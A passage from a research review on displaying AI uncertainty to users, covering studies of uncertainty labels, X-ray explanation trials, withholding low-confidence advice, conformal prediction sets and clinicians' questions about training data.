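In the second experiment, a new group of 80 people priced 16 homes each. Some saw only the range, while others also saw a rating for each type of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". The average weight of advice was 0.48 without the ratings and 0.45 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people who saw the ratings, the weight fell from 0.88 when both ratings were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. Again, the effects of the two types of uncertainty did not reliably differ.

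In an exploratory analysis, people rejected the AI's advice outright more often when they saw a high rating for either type of uncertainty, though the result for epistemic uncertainty narrowly missed statistical significance. Holstein and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people evaluated the advice more critically. But people may simply have taken the words "very high" as a stronger warning than a wide range. The ratings also compared each type of uncertainty with its level for other homes, not with the total uncertainty for the same home, so a type rated "very high" could still account for little of the total. The researchers did not measure whether the extra rejections were justified.

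*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) did find a difference between the types. In its experiment, 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. People relied on the AI less when shown either type of uncertainty than when shown none, and aleatoric uncertainty reduced reliance more. The weak trend in the first house-price experiment went the other way. *Layers of Uncertainty* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2025), an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, adds that people trusted predictions shown with low uncertainty more than predictions shown alone. Neither paper's summary mentions that participants had training in insurance or statistics, so the results shouldn't be applied to professionals.

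With results this inconsistent, a developer has no good reason to expect either label to make users more careful than the other.

### What critical care clinicians wanted to know

Professionals may care about the sources of a model's uncertainty more than these experiments suggest. In *Considerations for Visualizing Uncertainty in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Harrigan, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2021) interviewed five cardiac critical care clinicians at a children's hospital, four of whom had over ten years' experience with patients. The interviews covered a model, not yet in use, that takes heart rate, oxygen level and other bedside measurements and continuously estimates the probability of cardiac arrest in the next ten minutes.

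The five clinicians mostly wanted to know where the model's uncertainty came from, although the researchers had expected their trust to depend on how uncertain the model was. All five raised the problem of missing data, which they deal with every day. Four were less inclined to consider the model's output when they knew of a problem with the data, such as a sensor that had fallen off or a patient who had only just been connected. All five also wanted to see which measurements had changed the risk and the uncertainty.

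The amount of uncertainty mattered less because all five would reassess any patient whose predicted risk was rising. "Regardless of how much you don't trust the output, you'd still check in," one explained. This is sensible, since a bedside check takes little time and a missed cardiac arrest can be fatal. The probability that justifies a check is so low that even a very uncertain estimate will usually exceed it.

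Knowing why the model is unsure, however, can change what a clinician does. If the oxygen sensor has slipped off, the clinician can put it back. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" communicate this poorly. A missing measurement can count as aleatoric uncertainty, because training the model on more patients would not remove it, but "aleatoric uncertainty: high" suggests that nobody can do anything about it. "No oxygen reading for four minutes" is more useful and takes no training to understand.

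Five interviews can't show how common these views are, and the clinicians were describing what they would do with the model rather than using it. Still, their account suggests why the house-price experiments found so little. Participants in those experiments could respond to a source of uncertainty only by trusting the AI more or less.

### Pointing to the doubtful part

A system can also show which part of an input or answer is uncertain. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of showing uncertainty in chatbot answers. Its 192 participants saw eight medical questions that most lay people could not readily answer, along with prepared chatbot answers, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on each uncertain word.

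More detail did not make people more careful. Shading words according to the probability the model gave them made people agree with the chatbot more often, perhaps because they took unshaded words as confirmed. That probability is a poor guide to truth, because a word can get a low probability when a synonym would also fit, and a false number can get a high one. Showing scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

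Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, developed a more precise method for medical predictions. One part of the model tries to rebuild the patient's data from the features that the model uses to make its prediction. If it rebuilds a feature badly, the model has probably seen few similar cases. The method multiplies the error for each feature by that feature's importance to the prediction, then adds up the results:

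uncertainty = sum of (rebuilding error × importance)

In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer in a 71-year-old man. The total uncertainty was 0.92, of which 0.48 came from the entry "smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this said that yes or no was not enough and that they needed to know how much the man smoked. The explanation gave clinicians a specific question to ask the patient, which the total alone did not.

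The researchers then tested the method with five medical experts, who each looked at nine images of blood cells. Three of the model's predictions were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. For each image, the experts saw the prediction and its uncertainty score and said how much they agreed. In the 30 responses to wrong predictions, the experts agreed with the model 12 times.

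Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent overreliance. But half of those 30 responses were to predictions with low uncertainty scores, so an expert who agreed with them may have been using the score as intended. The paper doesn't report how many of the 12 were in that half. The study also had no comparison group without scores, so the scores may have prevented some mistakes. Confident errors were probably more common in the test than they would be in practice, since on blood-cell images the method gives a wrong prediction a higher uncertainty score than a right one about 93% of the time.

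After giving their first answer, the experts saw the parts of the image that had caused the uncertainty and said whether their confidence in the prediction had changed. Their confidence tended to rise for right predictions and fall for wrong predictions with high uncertainty. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and in four responses the experts became more confident in a wrong prediction. In all four, they said it was because the model was unsure about the same things they were.

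If a model is uncertain for the same reasons as an expert, the same features are difficult for both, but this is little evidence that the model's answer is right. Two people can agree on what makes a cell hard to identify and both identify it wrongly. This is a reason for caution about what Harrigan and colleagues suggest from the cardiac interviews, that a trustworthy model is one that is uncertain when the clinician is.

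### Boxes and typical examples on chest X-rays

The most detailed evidence on showing physicians the basis for an output comes from the 2024 chest X-ray trial in Jackson and colleagues' review. The trial included 220 US physicians, 132 in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Most were early in their careers; 166 were residents, so at least 78 of the radiologists must have been.

Each physician read eight X-rays. After opening each image, they saw a diagnosis from a simulated AI, a confidence score between 65% and 94%, and an explanation. One group's explanation was a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis, while the other group saw a typical example of the diagnosis beside the patient's X-ray. Six of the eight diagnoses were right, and the physicians could accept, edit or reject each one.

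| | Box around the region | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Physician correct when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Physician correct when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, boxes clearly beat typical examples, mostly because of two X-rays. Boxes raised accuracy from 46% to 64% for a rib fracture and from 80% to 97% for a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. Accuracy on the other six X-rays combined rose only from 93% to 97%. Boxes may help most with findings that are easy to miss but easy to recognise once someone points them out.

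When the AI's advice was wrong, physicians' accuracy was about 25% with either explanation. The small difference between the two could be chance, but each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses from the AI, so the trial could have missed a real difference. The trial also can't show how much the wrong advice lowered accuracy, because some physicians would have been wrong without it and none recorded a diagnosis before seeing it.

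Across all cases, physicians who saw boxes were right 76% of the time, and those who saw typical examples 71%. The AI was right 75% of the time, so even the physicians who saw boxes did only about as well as they would have by accepting every AI diagnosis. Because no group received advice without an explanation, the trial shows that boxes are better than typical examples but not whether either is better than no explanation.

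The researchers also measured how quickly physicians moved toward or away from the AI's diagnosis. Boxes led physicians to accept the advice faster whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers call "reliance without verification". Some of that speed may be harmless, since looking at a box takes less time than comparing two X-rays. But physicians spent no longer on wrong advice than on right advice, which would be surprising if they had been checking it carefully.

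Asking the physicians would not have revealed any of this. Those who saw boxes did not reliably rate the advice as more useful or feel more confident in their diagnoses than those who did not. Radiologists noticed the quality of the advice to some extent, rating correct advice 1.2 points more useful than wrong advice on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 0.4 points for the other physicians.

### Why the trial can't match explanations to confidence

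When the AI was right, the benefit of boxes depended on specialty and the displayed confidence. The table gives the odds of a correct diagnosis with a box divided by the odds with a typical example, calculated from the trial's statistical model. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Physicians | AI confidence 65–79% | AI confidence 80–94% |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and emergency medicine | 1.1 | 5.1 |
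| Radiologists | 3.1 | 1.8 |

Only the 5.1 and the 3.1 were statistically reliable. The trial therefore reports that boxes helped non-radiologists only when the AI was confident, and radiologists only when it was not. The radiologists' result is less clear-cut than this suggests, because their estimate at high confidence also favours boxes.

The trial's design doesn't support a rule that software should show boxes to emergency physicians when its confidence is high and to radiologists when its confidence is low.

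The researchers assigned the confidence scores at random. The scores averaged about 80%, close to the AI's true accuracy of 75%, but a diagnosis marked 92% was no more likely to be right than one marked 66%, so physicians who relied on the scores were misled. The trial therefore can't show whether physicians make good use of real confidence scores, or whether a low score helps them catch a wrong diagnosis. No score was below 65%, so the trial also can't show how physicians respond to very low scores.

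The explanations also changed with the scores. The researchers drew tight boxes and chose classic examples of each disease when confidence was high, and drew looser boxes and chose subtler examples when it was low. Non-radiologists may have gained at high confidence because a tight box showed them exactly where to look, regardless of the score. Radiologists may have done better with loose boxes because the alternative was an unconvincing example, which the researchers suggest made them sceptical. To separate the effect of the explanation from that of the score, an experiment would need to combine tight boxes with low scores and loose boxes with high ones.

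Real software may also produce worse explanations than these. Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples to imitate a high-performing system. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how a model reached its answer. A misplaced box could hide an error that a physician would otherwise have noticed.

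### Arrows when the advice is always right

Gaube and colleagues compared advice with and without an explanation, which consisted of arrows pointing to the relevant area of a chest X-ray. The 223 participants were 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians. Each read eight X-rays, six of which counted in the analysis. The advice included no confidence score.

Arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042). Radiologists improved by 3.4 points, which could be chance (p = 0.12). The paper's title emphasises the benefit to non-specialists, but the main analysis did not test whether the two groups gained different amounts, and the gains are not far apart. Radiologists also had less room to improve. Arrows seemed to help radiologists much more on the hardest X-ray than on the others.

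A bigger limitation is that the advice was always right. Physicians said whether they agreed with it, and the researchers counted every agreement as a correct diagnosis. If the arrows had made physicians more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong, the results would have looked the same. The researchers wanted to test an ideal case, and they acknowledge that physicians in their earlier experiment, which used the same X-rays, often failed to reject wrong advice. The arrows increased agreement but had little effect on physicians' confidence in their diagnoses.

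### Evidence that lay people can read

Lay users can check an AI's evidence if it is in a form they understand. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 non-expert online workers to review an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw how certain the AI was and could open the two documents it had used. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict. Another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, such as a conflict between the documents, and a third got no explanation.

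Participants in all three groups found the documents the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong, sure or unsure. But those who had a written explanation used the documents less often. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. This is worrying because the people most likely to accept a wrong verdict also relied more on the AI's explanation for it.

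Documents can even lead people to ignore the AI. In early trial sessions, people were so absorbed in reading them that the researchers changed the task to get them to consider the AI's verdict. Instead of deciding whether the claim was true, participants in the main experiment decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

Other research suggests that explanations without checkable evidence add little to a confidence score. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations could encourage people to accept an AI's recommendations without improving their performance more than confidence scores alone did.

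### When an explanation helps and when it only speeds acceptance

An explanation that helps people check an output should make them accept right advice more often and wrong advice less often. One that only persuades them will make them accept both more often. A hospital can easily confuse the two, because persuasion also raises average accuracy when the AI is usually right.

Suppose arrows make physicians 5.7 percentage points more likely to accept any advice. If the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 X-rays, the arrows add about 51 correct diagnoses and at most 6 errors. If the AI is unsure and right on only 550 of 1,000, they add about 31 correct diagnoses and up to 26 errors, which could offset most of the benefit. An explanation that only persuades is therefore least useful when the AI is uncertain, which is when users most need help. In those cases, it makes sense to state what is missing or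 unfamiliar before highlighting what supports the answer, though none of these experiments tested that order.

Marking the evidence is most likely to help non-specialist professionals when they can verify it once they know where to look. An emergency physician who missed a faint rib fracture can look again at the marked rib and press on the patient's chest to see if it hurts. If the model marks a pattern that only a radiologist could interpret, the physician cannot check it, and the mark may only lead them to accept the model's finding faster.

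Specialists will often have found the marked region already, so marking it helps them mainly on subtle or difficult images. On other images, they may learn more from being told the cause of the uncertainty, especially if they can fix it, as with a missing measurement or a poor image. Developers should watch for specialists who become more confident merely because the model is also uncertain.

Lay users need evidence they can interpret or a cause of uncertainty they can act on. A patient using an app to check a mole can't judge whether it has highlighted the right part of the border, so the highlight will probably just make the result more convincing. If the app instead displays "The photo is too dark, so please take another near a window," the patient learns why the result is uncertain and how to reduce that uncertainty.

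## Deciding whether the system should withhold advice when it is unsure

A system abstains when it gives no advice because its uncertainty is too high, as when an app asks for a better photo instead of judging a mole. Abstention protects users from an AI's least reliable advice, which people often follow even when they can see a low confidence score. But it also leaves users to handle the hardest cases without advice, and they may handle them differently than they would if there were no AI.

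### Setting the threshold

The developer chooses a measure of uncertainty and a threshold, and the system answers only when its uncertainty is below that threshold. A stricter threshold usually makes the answers more accurate but leaves more cases for the user.

Suppose the pneumonia software reads 1,000 X-rays and answers "present" or "absent" for each, with a confidence between 50% and 100%. A physician accepts every answer the software shows. When the software withholds its answer, the physician reads the X-ray unaided, which takes three extra minutes. The numbers are invented.

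| Minimum confidence to answer | X-rays answered | AI accuracy on those | AI errors | Physician errors on the rest | Total errors | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (answers everything) | 1,000 | 87.7% | 123 | 0 | 123 | none |
| 70% | 850 | 92.6% | 63 | 45 | 108 | 7.5 hours |
| 85% | 700 | 95.7% | 30 | 84 | 114 | 15 hours |
| 95% | 500 | 98.0% | 10 | 116 | 126 | 25 hours |

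The AI's answers become more accurate as the confidence threshold rises, but total errors are lowest at a threshold of 70%. When the AI's confidence is below 70%, it is right on 60% of X-rays and the physician on 70%, so the physician should read them. When its confidence is between 70% and 85%, the AI is right on 78% and the physician on 74%, so returning those X-rays to the physician adds errors as well as work. A developer who looked only at the accuracy of the AI's answers would choose the 95% threshold, which produces the most errors and takes the most time.

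Bakumenko and colleagues suggest checking an abstention policy before clinical use by plotting the share of cases answered against the error rate, then choosing the threshold for withholding advice with clinicians. The developer also needs to know how accurate users are on the cases the system would decline to answer, which are harder than average.

In practice, a system may have to withhold many predictions to avoid each error. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, an AI looking for cancer in prostate biopsies made 14 errors in 794 predictions. Flagging 175 predictions as unreliable left only one error, so pathologists would have to review about 13 flagged biopsies for each error avoided. On biopsies with atypical tissue, errors fell from 44 to 3, but the system flagged 80% of its predictions. Pathologists would therefore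 get little help with these hard-to-judge biopsies, and their own errors would add to those the AI still made.

### When low-confidence advice does harm

Withholding advice is worthwhile if users do better without it. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, looked for such cases among 200 knee MRI scans. Forty clinicians checked the scans for a ruptured anterior cruciate ligament, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. The AI's diagnosis came with a percentage showing how often similar diagnoses had been right, and a colour that warned of low confidence. The researchers also told clinicians not to rely completely on the AI, especially when its confidence was low.

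| Clinicians | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Errors corrected per person | Right answers lost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 sports medicine specialists | 96.5% | 98.2% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 sports medicine trainees | 89.8% | 96.2% | 15.7 | 3.1 |
| 15 other orthopaedic doctors | 79.0% | 95.5% | 36.1 | 4.5 |

The AI helped every group overall, but clinicians were less accurate with it than without it when it estimated the probability of a rupture at between about 5% and 53%. Mid-range outputs similarly reduced the accuracy of chest radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. The AI displayed a confidence of only 25% in that range, yet clinicians denied in later interviews that it had misled them.

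If a diagnosis on a yes-or-no question is right only 25% of the time, the opposite answer is right 75% of the time. A better cut-off between "normal" and "rupture" in the software might therefore have prevented some of the harm without withholding any advice.

Wang and colleagues estimated what would happen if the software hid its diagnosis whenever the probability was between 10% and 88%, as it was for 16 scans. On those scans, the AI's advice had made 55 of the clinicians' right answers wrong and corrected 27 errors. The ratio of harmful to helpful changes was about two to one in every group, so specialists were no better than the others at telling good low-confidence advice from bad. Hiding the diagnoses would have reduced total mistakes in 8,000 readings from 290 to 265.

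Even that modest gain is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the range using the same readings they tested it on. They also assumed that when the AI's diagnosis was hidden, clinicians would read the scan exactly as they had without AI. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated hiding predictions using emergency department records from two hospitals. Hiding unreliable predictions gave better results than clinicians alone when the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. The researchers caution that nobody knows how this would affect real clinicians' trust and thinking, and that a system might hide predictions more often for some groups of patients than for others.

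### What clinicians do when the AI defers

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested the assumption that when an AI's advice is withheld, people decide as they would without AI. They asked 259 clinicians to judge separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were contributing to hospital patients' acute respiratory failure. Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw every prediction, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that the researchers knew to be mostly wrong.

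The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False alarms among patients without the condition | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses among patients with it | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the wrong predictions restored most of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then missed more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they had without AI. Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant.

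Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad each type of error is. If a missed diagnosis and a false alarm are equally bad, the table implies that for 100 patients with a condition and 100 without, there would be 66 errors without AI, 87 with the wrong predictions shown and 67 with them hidden. If a missed diagnosis is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as it was for the emergency physician who treats above 10%, the weighted totals are 378, 439 and 435. Hiding the wrong predictions is then barely better than showing them, and both are worse than having no AI.

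Clinicians had to confirm beforehand that they understood a deferral did not indicate whether the condition was present. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that conditions with visible predictions came to mind more easily. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue may also have affected the results.

Physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have less medical training than physicians, seemed to benefit more when the AI deferred instead of showing a wrong prediction. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 51% when they saw wrong predictions and was 66% when the AI deferred. Physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59% with wrong predictions and was 63% when the AI deferred. The study was too small to test whether the groups really differed.

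### How people who consider themselves experts respond

Withholding some advice can also change how people respond to later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. They had 455 online participants make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two equally good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

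One group received advice on every decision. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its advice was likely to help. On two decisions chosen at random from the third through sixth, these participants saw "No advice available." On the last two decisions, everyone received advice to switch to a good option they had not chosen, and the researchers recorded who switched.

The researchers counted participants as experts if their rating of their own financial skill was in roughly the top 30%. In the final sample, 115 people met the cut-off.

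| | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who accepted later advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who accepted later advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden reported by self-rated experts, from 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Mental burden reported by others, from 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The effect of abstention differed reliably between self-rated experts and other participants (p = 0.016), but the changes within each group are less certain. The drop among the other participants could easily be due to chance. For the self-rated experts, the paper's regression without control variables implies a p-value of about 0.07. Participants' accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention, so their belief in their own skill seems to have mattered more than their actual skill.

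Abstention may have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than increased it. Among self-rated experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell over time from about 57% to 41% in the group that always received advice. In the group with abstention, acceptance was 61% before the first missing recommendation and 67% afterwards.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to cognitive burden, the effort of comparing each recommendation with one's own judgment. Confident users must repeatedly decide whether to give up an answer they believe in, so fewer recommendations mean less work. Less confident users don't get the same relief, because they still have to solve the problem when the system withholds advice.

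The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers estimated that lower burden raised acceptance among self-rated experts by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2), a small part of the 15-point difference. They report that abstention had almost no effect apart from burden, but their model assumed that any such effect was the same for both groups, so a rise in one group and a fall in the other would cancel out. Participants also rated the burden only after all eight decisions, so those who had accepted the advice may have remembered the work as easier.

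The results on accuracy are exploratory. Abstention affected final accuracy more favourably for self-rated experts than for the others (p = 0.036). The experts' acceptance also seemed to rise more when their first answer was wrong, but the study had too few such cases to establish this.

The study's design limits what a hospital or bank can conclude. The AI withheld advice at random, so the experiment can't show how people respond when missing advice signals uncertainty. Its advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could do no harm. With a real system, the same users might also accept more wrong advice. Where the AI gave one group no advice, it recommended a different good option to the other group, even if they had already chosen well. These needless suggestions may have annoyed confident users, although the researchers found no link between how often the AI disagreed with these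 users and how often they later accepted its advice.

### Building a set of possible answers

A system that is too unsure to give one diagnosis can list several. Conformal prediction decides how long the list should be. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the common version, which works like this for a target of 90%:

1. Collect past patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use to train the model. Suppose there are 99.
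2. Give each patient a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. If the model gave it 60%, the score is 0.4.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, meaning every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%.

If a patient has a 72% probability of pneumonia, 18% of heart failure and 10% of a collapsed lung, the system gives the set "pneumonia or heart failure". If the probability of pneumonia is 95%, the set contains only pneumonia. If the three probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%, it contains all three conditions.

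The method works because the score of a new patient who resembles the past ones is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which means the set has at least a 90% chance of including the correct diagnosis. This is true even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model needs longer sets. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the method to chatbots by asking each medical question repeatedly and using the share of replies that pick an option as that option's probability.

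### What 90% coverage promises

Coverage is the share of sets that contain the right answer. The 90% is an average over patients, although Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers wrongly describe the sets as measuring uncertainty for each individual patient. The average can hide poor coverage for the patients who most need a careful answer. A system that covers 95% of 900 easy cases but only 45% of 100 hard ones still has 90% coverage overall.

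*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) tested a standard method on images of abdominal organs. The method met its overall coverage target, but it listed two or more options for only 10 of 17,778 images, and its coverage was too low on the most uncertain images. The paper proposes choosing the method's settings to reduce the largest coverage shortfall at any level of uncertainty.

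The guarantee also averages over all the groups of past patients the developer might have collected. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this averaging may encourage clinicians to rely on groups that are too small. With 19 past patients and a 90% target, there is about a 1 in 20 chance that the system's true coverage is below 77%. That 77% threshold rises to about 85% with 99 patients and about 88% with 999.

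### Whether sets help people decide

A set doesn't show how likely each option is. "Pneumonia or heart failure" could mean 72% and 18%, or 45% for each. A set can also omit a diagnosis that should be treated. In the example above, it would leave out pneumonia at 12%, even though the emergency physician should treat it at any probability above 10%. The coverage target doesn't depend on how dangerous each missed disease is. Hullman and colleagues conclude that a calibrated probability gives clear guidance for a decision, but that the best way to use a set is often undefined.

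Experiments with people have had mixed results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists in three tasks, though they were not always faster than people without help. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found that on easy images, sets were no better than a single suggestion or a fixed-length list, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage on images unlike the model's training images, especially when the sets were small.

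The closest evidence from clinicians concerns lists of fixed length. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 patients each. Compared with radiologists who had no AI, those who saw a chatbot's five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification, were 2.5 percentage points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate. The list contained the right diagnosis for 80% of patients, but its first entry was right for only 65%, so radiologists still had to choose among the entries. The single diagnosis was right for 80%, which may explain part of its advantage.

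Long sets can also distract specialists. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the labels several experts gave to the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included others that the experts considered unlikely.

### Choosing for each group of users

None of these experiments compared withheld advice, a low score and a set of options in the same users, so the table combines indirect evidence with judgement.

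| User | Withhold advice | Show advice with a low score | Show a set of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task expert | Suitable where experts are more accurate alone; check for missed diagnoses | Suitable if the probability is calibrated and the expert has a threshold for action | Useful as a check for something overlooked; unlikely options waste time |
| Non-specialist professional | Suitable if a specialist can take over | Risky beside a definite diagnosis, even with a warning | Could help in choosing the next test, if each option has a probability |
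| Lay user | Suitable only with a clear next step | Likely to pass for an answer | May help with unfamiliar choices; unsuitable for self-diagnosis without a clinician |

When the system is unsure, it should by default show professionals a calibrated probability rather than withhold its advice, because even a 12% chance of a dangerous disease may be reason enough to act. The developer should withhold advice only if tests show that users do better without it. Withholding some advice may help self-rated experts who have stopped considering it, because they might pay more attention if it came less often. The developer would still need to check that they did not also accept more wrong advice.

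When the system withholds advice, its message should name what it has not assessed. "Pneumonia not assessed; this does not make it less likely" is harder to misread than "the model defers to you", though the first wording is untested. For a lay user, the message must also say where to get an answer. Otherwise, someone whose mole the app can't assess may assume it found nothing wrong.

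## What clinicians ask to know about a model's data and validation

A system confident enough to give advice can still be wrong about a patient unlike those in its training data. Suppose the pneumonia software displays 80% for someone at a small-town clinic. That number is based on earlier patients with similar X-rays, so it is a good guide only if the new patient resembles them. The number doesn't show whether this is true, so a clinician may ask where it comes from.

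A difference in how common the disease is can alone make the number badly wrong. Suppose the developers calibrated the software at a hospital where 30% of the people X-rayed had pneumonia, but only 5% have it at the clinic. At the hospital, an output of 80% means the X-ray raised the odds of pneumonia from 0.43 to 4, a factor of 9.3. At the clinic, the same factor raises the odds from 0.053 to 0.49, which is a probability of 33%, but the software still displays 80%. The error could be even larger if the software also reads the clinic's X-rays less well than the hospital's.

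Ideally, a system would report more uncertainty for unfamiliar patients. In *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, Kelly (2026) argues that developers should have to prove that their systems do this. They should also show that the systems' probabilities match outcomes overall and within subgroups, such as age groups. In Kelly's view, clear explanations encourage clinicians to try a system, but validation should decide whether a hospital deploys it.

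### Eight clinicians and eight AI experts

In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians from five specialties, including oncology and radiology, and eight people who had developed AI for healthcare or helped introduce it. They asked both groups what clinicians need to know. After some general questions, participants looked at three documents describing the same model in different formats and said what was useful or missing.

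Most people in both groups wanted clinicians to be able to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data. Their other requests overlapped only partly:

| Topic | Clinicians | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the training data | Wanted it | Wanted it |
| Balance of the training data | Wanted it after seeing it in an example | Raised it before seeing the example |
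| Inclusion and exclusion criteria | Wanted them | No separate request reported |
| Number of patients | Wanted it | Wanted it |
| Performance measures | Wanted measures tied to decisions | Warned against chasing a single high score |
| Uncertainty bands | No request reported | Wanted them |
| Specific limits on use | Wanted them | Wanted them, but needed clinicians' help to write them |
| Locking the software outside its scope | Divided | Considered it safest |
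| Pop-up warnings outside its scope | Divided | Suggested them |

The AI experts wanted uncertainty bands so that clinicians could see when the model was handling an unusual case. In other studies, some clinicians wanted this kind of information too. In Rahman (2026), *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, six of 14 Australian intensive care doctors and nurses wanted systems to show how certain a prediction was and whether it might be biased. Some of the 11 Dutch clinicians whom Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* said that seeing the model's certainty would make a prediction more trustworthy. Both studies focused on how to present and explain individual predictions, so their participants may have been more likely to mention certainty than clinicians responding to the documents that Mingels and colleagues used.

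The clinicians in Mingels and colleagues' study were probably more interested in AI than most. The researchers invited 26 and 18 declined, eight of them for lack of time. All who took part worked in specialised hospitals and had already encountered AI tools at work. The researchers stopped when they reached their quota of eight people per group, so further interviews might have produced new requests.

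Some requests came up only after participants saw an example, so it isn't clear how much clinicians would have wanted the information without one. Röber and colleagues provide better evidence of spontaneous interest. In five of their 11 interviews, clinicians raised topics such as the training data, the validation or the number of patients without being asked.

### Where the data came from

Knowing where the data came from helps a clinician judge how far the model's results apply locally. One Dutch clinician was willing to extrapolate from a Dutch population to their own hospital but still wanted to see the patients' characteristics.

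In *Trust criteria for artificial intelligence in health*, Kostick-Quenet, Lang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 physicians, six nurse coordinators and 18 patients about a planned model for heart failure. The model would predict survival after surgeons implant a left ventricular assist device, a pump that helps a failing heart. Physicians and patients cared more about where the data came from than about how the algorithm processed them. The researchers call information about the data "source explainability", to distinguish it from explanations of how the algorithm works.

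The physicians gave practical reasons for this. One would accept only data on the latest pump, because the national registry also included older devices. The same physician said that one-year survival at their clinic had risen from 75%, the national average at the time, to the low 90s after the team changed how it managed patients. A model calibrated to that average would have underestimated survival at the clinic by more than 15 percentage points, however well it described the individual patient.

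Local data can also give false reassurance. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) tested a model with five psychologists at a Danish online clinic. The model suggests which of four treatments suits a new patient. The psychologists worried little about bias because the model had been trained on data from the clinic's own patients, and one hoped it might even reduce human prejudice. But the training data treated the choices of the clinic's psychologists as the correct answers. If they tended to overlook depression in men, the model could learn the same pattern, and testing it against their past choices would not reveal the problem.

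A clinician needs to ask who labelled a model's training data as well as who the patients were. In *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, Rainey, McFadden and Gill (2026) quote a medical physicist who said that specialists in Northern Ireland and France would outline regions on scans differently, so models trained on their work would learn different outlines.

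### Who and what the data leave out

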